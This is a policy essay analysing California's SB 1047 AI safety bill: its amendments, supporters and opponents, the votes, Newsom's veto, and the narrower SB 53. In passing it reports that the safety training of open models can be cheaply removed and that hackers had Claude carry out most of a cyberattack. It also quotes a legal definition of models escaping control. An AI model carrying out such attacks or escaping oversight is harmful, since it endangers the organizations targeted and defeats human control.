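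Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Each developer would write its own protocol, and the state would punish those that failed to publish one or lied about following it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically prevent a terrorist from misusing its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

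The committee approved the bill on August 15 with many amendments. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. The overview usually attributes the amendments to unnamed "stakeholders", so Anthropic's letter is the best guide to who wanted what.

| Provision | Before August | Final bill | Who had asked |
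|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic; others worried about overhead |
| Civil penalties | Available before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, for a similar limit |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor | Anthropic, for the link to the protocol |
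| Certificate of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with no new criminal liability | Anthropic |
| Details of tests | Due before training | Due before release | Anthropic, for more flexibility |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the new division | Public, with redactions | Anthropic |
| Prices for computing and models | Uniform price schedule | No rule | Anthropic, startups and larger companies |
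| Fine-tuning | No permanent minimum | $10 million minimum | Anthropic, for a similar figure; also meant to help open-source developers |
| Contractors' whistleblower programs | Contractors ran their own | Contractors could use the developer's | Anthropic, which wanted contractors left out |

The match between Anthropic's letter and the amendments doesn't prove that the company caused the changes. Other companies had made some of the same complaints, and Wiener had been negotiating with open-source developers for months. An appropriations committee also has its own reason to save money, and Pluribus News noted that dropping the new division would probably make the bill cheaper.

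Some amendments made the bill stricter. They let the state issue binding rules for auditors, instead of only guidance, and seek penalties from an auditor who knowingly misrepresented the facts. Legislators also narrowed the exception for public information. According to Calvin, a developer could no longer escape responsibility by showing that an expert could have pieced together the recipe for a biological weapon from obscure papers.

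On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He praised the requirement to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, and said that tying liability to the protocol's quality would push companies to invest in safety research.

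Several of Anthropic's requests had failed. The bill still included the duties on cloud companies, the open-ended category of other grave harms, and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Anthropic also worried that the attorney general could use injunctions too broadly, and that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care", a vague standard to check before anything had gone wrong.

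In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic stopped short of directly asking him to sign the bill. When it endorsed Wiener's narrower SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047. This was harsher than its letter, in which it had called the required protocols flexible and said their details were up to the companies.

### Who took which side

The amendments did not win over the other large developers. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. In the same week as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI announced its opposition, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government.

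Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, circulated a letter against the bill in June, and more than 100 startups signed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Hardly any startup could spend $100 million on training one model, but many built their products on larger companies' models and feared the bill would make those models harder to get.

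Prominent AI researchers also opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image database helped start the deep learning boom, wrote in an opinion piece that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors.

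Some of the most important opponents were Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, who had helped lead the fight against SOPA, was now the senior Democrat on the House science committee. On August 7, she wrote to Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight California Democrats in the House then wrote to Newsom. On August 19, after the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill had improved but still had substantial problems. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill (Lincoln Daily News, *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature*).

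On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig that called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Bengio told reporters that companies were too caught up in a race for profit to manage the risks alone and said, "We simply can't let them grade their own homework", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

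More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which opposed the bill. In the encryption and SOPA fights, companies and their engineers had mostly been allies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already opened its analysis for a June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with a general warning about AI from current and former employees of AI companies.

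SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, also supported the bill. Musk did too, although his company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover.

Both sides had famous researchers and people with money at stake. Legislators who doubted the engineers in 2011 had few experts to cite, but in 2024 a legislator could cite a founder of the field for either vote. Anthropic suggested that one reason for the split was the speed of AI progress, which made rules urgent but also meant nobody yet knew what they should be. Experts who agreed on both points could still disagree about whether to legislate that year.

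### The votes

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists every vote on the bill. Opposition grew over the summer, even though the August amendments removed much of what critics had attacked.

| Date in 2024 | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
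| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

The most likely explanation is that the opponents organized late. The Senate had passed the bill before the startups sent their letter and before members of Congress got involved. Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters, who it thought had taken too long to see how much opposition the bill's unnecessary burdens were creating.

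The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 on the evening of the vote, and Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gave 45–15. Both are probably early counts, since Assembly members can add their votes later that day if the result stays the same. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49–15, which has the correct total but one too many votes in favor.

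Nine of the 16 opponents were Republicans and seven were Democrats. Two Republicans voted for the bill. Fifteen members did not vote, which in California has the same effect as voting no.

Unlike most of the bills Newsom vetoed that year, SB 1047 had passed with too few votes for an override. The Senate's 30 votes were three more than an override required, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the 54 needed there.

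### What the polls asked

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on the question. In a late August poll, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. 70% of respondents supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

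In a poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 28% of respondents were in favor and 46% were against. The Chamber told them that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought companies would leave California.

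The Chamber's question was more misleading, because the $100 million minimum already excluded almost every small startup. But the institute's question mentioned no costs. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety tests and disliked the idea of fining small companies. They don't show what voters would have thought after hearing both descriptions. Few voters probably knew the bill well enough to have a settled opinion.

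### The veto message

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Contrary to OpenAI's main argument, he also wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

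Fixing Newsom's complaint about small models would require a broader law, while fixing his complaint about basic functions would require a narrower one. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two complaints are consistent if the state regulates AI by its use. Strict rules would then apply to a small model that helps diagnose patients but not to a large one that drafts emails. But such a law could miss the harms Wiener had in mind, because a terrorist who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a weapon is not using it in a high-risk setting.

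Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology and were based on evidence about where AI was heading, which he called an "empirical trajectory analysis". He did not say what such an analysis would have to show. The bill let a state agency revise the compute threshold every year, but Newsom was right that it would miss cheap but dangerous models, because the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum.

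In his veto message, Newsom left out most of the arguments opponents had campaigned on. He wrote nothing about open-weight models, startups, liability, audits or the shutdown rule. He mentioned innovation and opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not claim that any of them would leave.

Newsom had been more open about such worries earlier in September at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He hinted there that he would veto the bill, according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*, and spoke of a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. His veto message is therefore not a complete list of his concerns.

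Many supporters of the bill suspected that lobbying and Newsom's national ambitions had mattered more to the veto than compute thresholds. The circumstances are consistent with that, since the largest AI companies, prominent investors and the most powerful Democrat in San Francisco had all asked him to veto a bill that his own party had passed. But a governor who sincerely thought the bill was badly designed would also have vetoed it, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

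On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of researchers led by Li would help the state develop new guardrails, Fortune reported. He may have found Li's criticism convincing, or he may have wanted a respected scientist to support a decision he had already made. Either way, he could choose an expert who agreed with him because the experts were divided.

### Vetoes in Virginia and New York

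Governors have also vetoed AI bills unrelated to frontier models. Virginia's HB 2094 covered AI systems that make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It regulated AI by how people used it, which was close to what Newsom had said he wanted. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. He argued that Virginia already had laws against discrimination and other abuses, that a rigid framework could not keep up with the industry, that small firms without legal departments would bear the heaviest burden, and that the bill would cost the state jobs and investment.

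Governors Newsom and Youngkin both said AI was moving too fast for the bill they vetoed, though California's bill sorted AI systems by size and Virginia's by use. A sponsor who redesigns a bill to answer one governor's veto message may therefore find that the next governor objects to the new design too. A modest bill can also be vetoed. New York's governor rejected one that dealt only with warning users that AI output might be inaccurate.

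## The arguments against SB 1047, premise by premise

Newsom used only some of the opponents' arguments in his veto message. Over the summer, opponents had argued that SB 1047 would end open-weight releases, that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of models, that size is a poor measure of danger, that the feared catastrophes were speculative, and that the matter belonged to Congress. Each argument depends partly on what the bill required, which legislators kept changing, so a critic could describe the July draft accurately and still be wrong about the bill that reached Newsom in September.

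### The end of open-weight releases

Critics usually called open-weight models "open source". The version of their argument that best survives the amendments goes like this:

1. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot control the copies, and other people can remove their safeguards.
2. SB 1047 would hold the developer responsible for catastrophic harm done with a copy.
3. No sensible developer would accept that responsibility.
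4. Developers would therefore stop releasing the weights of covered models.

Developers do lose control of open models. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, noted that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning away an open model's safety training. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

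The premise about responsibility is partly true. The final text would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep a model and its derivatives, including unmodified copies, from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Developers would not have been automatically liable for whatever a user did. The attorney general would have had to show a violation, such as releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. But the attorney general could also have sought monetary and punitive damages, which after a catastrophe might have far exceeded the civil penalty.

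Whether developers would have accepted that responsibility depends on how dangerous the model is. If tests showed that a covered model gave no real help with a critical harm, its developer could have published it. If tests showed that the model did help, the developer would have had to explain why releasing it was reasonable when anyone could remove the safeguards for a few dollars. Brookings acknowledged that a jury might well have disagreed. The opponents were therefore largely right about the effect on dangerous models, and the supporters' best answer is that such models should stay private.

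Lofgren nearly accepted this in her August 7 letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that the risks of releasing potentially dangerous models might justify the precaution, but that current evidence suggested otherwise. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had just advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them.

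The bill would not have affected the open models of that summer. Meta reported training its largest, Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the bill's threshold of 10^26. Researchers worried about later models. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who signed the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), wrote that open models were essential for AI research, including research on safety. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, told Wiener that they shared the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

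### The shutdown rule and released copies

Many critics relied on the simpler claim that developers would have to be able to shut down copies of their models that other people had downloaded. GZERO Media reported that Y Combinator called this a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models if they feared that someone would delete the models.

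The claim is false of the final text, which limited the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also concluded that the duty did not cover copies in other people's hands.

Earlier drafts were less clear about whose computers a full shutdown covered. The April draft defined it as stopping "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the control "of a person". This probably meant the developer, but a strict reader could take it to include anyone who had downloaded the model. Brookings was therefore too confident when it said that previous versions had unambiguously required the computers to be in the developer's control.

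In June, legislators exempted models that anyone could obtain under an open license, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The June 20 text applied the shutdown duty to "a covered model" without conditions, and to derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was. The stronger reading was that the duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, because the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. But Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, overstated the case when he told Lofgren that the bill was clear on this point. In August, legislators limited the duty to covered models that the developer controlled.

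Marcus told Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the duty did not apply once a model had left the developer's control. That was the better reading of the June text and is clearly true of the final text.

Two related worries remained after the amendments. Lofgren had written that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer could shut it down at any time. A startup that uses the model through the developer's servers does face that risk, but the developer could cut it off even without the bill. The other worry came from the rule that cloud companies be able to cut off their largest customers, who could then have lost the use of a model they had downloaded.

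Andreessen Horowitz compared kill switches with encryption backdoors, arguing that hackers could exploit either. The comparison would be apt if developers had to build a remote control into every downloaded copy of a model, but it is weak if a company only has to be able to switch off its own servers.

### Jail for developers

Y Combinator also promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The claim was false of the final bill, which had no criminal penalties, and misleading about earlier versions.

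The April draft required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, why it considered its model safe. Perjury in California requires willfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so a prediction that merely turned out to be wrong would not qualify. The draft also excused certain good-faith errors if the developer reported them promptly and stopped using the model.

Andreessen Horowitz objected more persuasively that company officers would have had to swear to imprecise judgments, such as how likely a safety protocol was to fail. Their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. A prosecutor might have been able to stretch the perjury clause to punish a poor judgment, depending on how it was interpreted, but the August amendments removed the clause before this was tested.

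Critics made three other claims about the text that depend on the draft:

| Claim | Earlier drafts | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that nobody can misuse a model | Exaggerated: the April standard was to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | False: the standard was reasonable care |
| Developers must follow guidance that does not exist yet | True in April that they had to implement all applicable guidance, including any written later | False: they only had to consider it |
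| Any startup that modifies a covered model falls under the law | A matter of interpretation: Andreessen Horowitz thought so, but Brookings thought it had misread the definition of "developer" | False: only expensive fine-tuning made a startup a developer |

### A startup that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, for slightly more than $100 million, and releases the weights. A startup downloads the model and fine-tunes it. At the same price per operation, the startup could buy about 2 × 10^24 operations for $2 million, or about 1.2 × 10^25 for $12 million.

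The startup would count as a developer only if its fine-tuning met both of the bill's thresholds, $10 million in cost and 3 × 10^25 operations. At these prices, that many operations would cost $30 million, so even the $12 million project would not meet the second threshold.

| | $2 million | $12 million | Over $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the new model | Unclear | Derivative | New covered model |
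| The startup's safety duties | None | None | All the duties of a developer |
| The original developer's duties | Those for the model it released | Those for the model it released, including reasonable care about this derivative | Those for the model it released, but not for the startup's model as a derivative |

It is unclear whether the $2 million copy counts as a derivative, because the bill's definition seems to leave out cheaply fine-tuned copies, though legislators probably meant to include them. If the startup built its copy into an app, the copy might also have counted under a separate clause about models combined with other software.

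This gap would not have helped the original developer much. Before training, the developer would have needed a protocol that described in detail how its tests assessed the risk of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning. It would not have had to monitor the startup, shut down the startup's copy or report the startup's safety incidents. But if the startup's model helped somebody cause a catastrophe, the attorney general could have asked whether the original release had been reasonable.

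In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi wrote that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. This is wrong for the $12 million startup because it leaves out the computation test, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz included in *Guide to SB 1047*.

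If computing became 60% cheaper between the original training and the fine-tuning, $12 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations. The startup would then count as a developer under the bill and need its own safety protocol and an annual audit. Opponents' concern about startups was therefore reasonable for a few well-funded ones in later years, but not for the typical company that adapts an open model.

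### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng's essay compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. The argument has three premises:

1. Whether a general-purpose technology is dangerous depends on what people build with it.
2. Its maker cannot foresee or prevent every harmful use.
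3. Rules for particular applications can prevent the serious harms and leave harmless uses alone.
4. Legislators should therefore regulate applications, not models.

Supporters could accept that nobody can foresee every use, because the bill only required reasonable care to prevent a short list of catastrophes. Anthropic's point about laptops also applies to motors, because an AI developer, unlike a laptop or motor manufacturer, can train its product to refuse dangerous requests. Ng replied that people can bypass refusals in closed models and remove them from open ones.

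The main disagreement is over whether rules for applications would prevent the harms on the bill's list. Such rules work well when a hospital or an employer uses AI, because a regulator can inspect it, but someone planning a biological attack wouldn't seek a regulator's approval. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already punishes people who build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws mostly apply after someone has acted, however. Mowshowitz added that nobody could enforce limits on use once a dangerous system existed (thezvi, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). Supporters also argued that developers were in the best position to prevent critical harms, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing journal Communications of the ACM.

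Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, offered a stronger version of this argument in the August 19 letter from the House Science Committee Democrats. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such rules would work whichever model an attacker had used, including a foreign one. But they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no special equipment, or about a model that causes damage while acting with little human oversight. So the premise that rules for applications are enough holds for most uses of AI and for some weapons, but fails for much of what the bill covered.

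### Size as a measure of danger

Newsom and Andreessen Horowitz both attacked the compute threshold, but with opposite worries. Newsom thought it would miss small, dangerous models, and the investors thought it would soon catch startups. Their shared argument is:

1. SB 1047 selects models by the computation used in training and its cost.
2. Neither is a good measure of what a model can do or where people will use it.
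3. The bill would therefore miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.
4. A law with those faults is worse than waiting for a better one.

Size did decide which models the bill covered. A model had to meet both thresholds, although the Communications of the ACM column presents them as alternatives. Developers of covered models had to test them and plan for emergencies, but whether they could release a model depended on the risk it posed.

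Andreessen Horowitz noted that training computation for AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and that 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" would apply to today's smartphones. That is a good objection to a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. Some of the firm's other evidence was weaker. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and companies had trained these three from scratch. To show that startups would reach the $100 million minimum, it cited the money they had raised from investors, which is not the cost of training one model.

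Wiener replied that the largest models had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm, and that the $100 million minimum excluded the vast majority of developers. The minimum answered the investors' objection well, since it would keep excluding small companies as computing got cheaper. But it didn't address Newsom's objection that the smaller models the bill excluded could be just as dangerous.

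Evidence since then has mostly supported Newsom's argument. On September 12, 2024, seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more of this training and with more time to think. A threshold based on training computation does not include the computation a model uses while answering.

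DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then showed how cheap such a model could be. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the model's final training at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model's published size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained this model further in reasoning and released the weights of the result, R1, which roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. SB 1047 would not have covered either model.

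Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models also lagged the best closed ones by only about three months on average. If a dangerous ability first appears in a large closed model, people may soon be able to download another model that has it and is either below the threshold or made by a company outside California's practical reach.

This makes the premise about measurement much stronger than it was in 2024. A threshold can still be useful, because the companies that spend the most on training still tend to reach new abilities first, and testing their models can give early warning. R1 also doesn't clearly support Newsom's preference for regulating by use, because it was a cheap general-purpose model that wasn't tied to a high-risk setting. Measuring abilities directly would avoid the measurement problem, but a legislature would still have to decide which of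 the many thousands of models need testing.

Legislators have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the minimum training cost with tests of a company's revenue or spending. California's current definition of a frontier model, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, still requires more than 10^26 operations but counts those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sets no minimum training cost, and developers instead count as "large" if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A draft federal law of June 2026 also uses 10^26 operations and a revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, defines a company's spending on AI development broadly enough to include fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Revenue and spending tests protect small companies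 better than a cost test for each model, but they would also miss a capable model from a small developer.

### Speculative catastrophe

Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and urged legislators to base rules "on science, not science-fiction". Lofgren made the more careful case:

1. Legislators should base safety rules on evidence.
2. There was little scientific evidence that advanced models would help cause mass casualties, and the tests for such dangers were immature.
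3. AI was already causing other harms, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes, which the bill ignored.
4. California should therefore set the bill aside for further study.

SB 1047 did not cover those other harms, but the legislature was considering them in separate bills. Wiener sent Lofgren a list of nine other AI bills, on subjects including deepfakes and automated decisions, and explained that California usually considers such proposals one at a time. Newsom signed many AI bills that year. The third premise is therefore true of SB 1047, but it is a poor reason to reject the bill.

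The complaint about immature science was better founded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published only a draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, though Gandhi cited it as if it were finished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned in a comment on the open letter that companies would copy each other's safety practices to protect themselves in court. The bill gave them some reason to, because one factor in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care was how its protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. But a rival's better protocol would also have counted against a company that did less.

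Wiener answered that a legislature waiting for complete standards would never act. He cited biologists and AI companies that already took the danger of biological weapons seriously. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) expected the bill to encourage safety research, which would help the science mature.

Both sides accepted that laws need evidence but disagreed about what kind. Legislators who require proof that harm has occurred cannot prevent the first catastrophe. Requiring only proof of a dangerous ability lets them act earlier, but they will sometimes regulate a danger that never arrives. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting may "make mitigation impossible". In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom took a middle position, praising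 federal work on "demonstrable risks".

Researchers have since measured some of these abilities. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22% correctly on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

Companies also changed their assessments of the risks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had definitive proof. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about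 30 organizations, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the damage was far below the bill's definition of a critical harm.

An AI model that can answer questions may still not help someone make a virus, and the best experiment on this gives the skeptics some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for producing a virus. One group had AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether AI had helped. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which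 are much weaker than today's.

Lofgren's premise about evidence was defensible in August 2024, when it rested mostly on a lack of measurements. It is now much weaker for dangerous knowledge and cyberattacks. The published evidence remains mixed on whether a novice could carry out a biological attack with AI's help. The incidents of 2026 have also given legislators a different kind of evidence.

### A matter for Congress

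Of all the opponents, OpenAI (2024) made the fullest case for leaving frontier AI to the federal government. Its letter to Wiener of August 21 amounts to this:

1. The harms that SB 1047 addresses, such as biological weapons, are matters of national security.
2. Federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, while separate state laws would divide scarce talent and burden companies with conflicting rules.
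3. The federal government will act in time.
4. California should therefore leave frontier models to the federal government.

Most supporters would have agreed that the harms concern national security. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it or where its requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. No other state had a comparable law in 2024, so the conflicts between state laws that opponents warned of were still a prediction.

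Andreessen Horowitz added a constitutional version of the argument, claiming that the bill's burden on interstate commerce was excessive relative to its benefits. The firm relied on opinions in a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's pork rules. A majority of the justices in that case endorsed weighing such burdens against benefits, but the Court still rejected the challenge to California's law. How a court would have weighed SB 1047 is open to interpretation.

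The firm also noticed that the bill did not require a developer to have any connection to California. Wiener maintained that the duties applied to companies doing business in the state, so moving their headquarters would not exempt them. The operative sections do not state this condition, though a court would probably have required some connection. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that people could still publish open models in another state and Californians could download them. A federal law would close that gap within the United States but not abroad.

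The argument depends most on the premise that the federal government will act in time. OpenAI said it supported federal measures including a presidential order, voluntary commitments by companies, and bills to back the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, fund research and train workers. None of the three bills it named would have required developers to test models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. Wiener said that, apart from a law on TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Gandhi added that Congress could override California at any time by passing its own law.

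Lofgren and Eshoo had fought to protect California's privacy and clean air laws from federal preemption, but they wrote that AI was one of the cases in which a state should defer. After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Twenty months later, House members from both parties released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

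## The narrower laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois

Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI when California tried again. Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York and Illinois now have laws based largely on the same text. All three laws leave out most of what SB 1047's opponents had attacked, including the shutdown rule, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty of reasonable care. The opponents did not persuade these states to stay out of regulating frontier AI, but they strongly influenced the laws the states passed.

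### The report Newsom commissioned

The group of researchers that Newsom announced on the day of the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill, quotes the report at length.

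The group told legislators to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. Its central recommendation was transparency. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and the group argued that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the dangers of their products. It said a law should get that information to policymakers and outside experts.

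The report also favored independent evaluation and an incident-reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It suggested broader whistleblower protections, because a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on evidence. He now had a report that he had commissioned and that one of SB 1047's best-known critics had helped lead, so he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed its advice. SB 53 had begun as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate had passed it 37–0 in that form. In July, after the report came out, Wiener took advantage of Newsom's position and added the transparency rules.

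Legislators did not follow all of the report's advice. The group had cautioned against using a developer's size to decide whom a law covers because small companies can build powerful models, with DeepSeek as its example. SB 53's main duties nevertheless apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The group also wanted a way to update thresholds or replace them with other measures. Under SB 53 the state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

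### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have escaped the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

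A large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company has to follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

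The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so each company decides which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. But a company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 contains close to half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It leaves out the other half, which would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan contributed to it.

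Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois limit their main penalties in the same way.

### Who asked for the cuts in California

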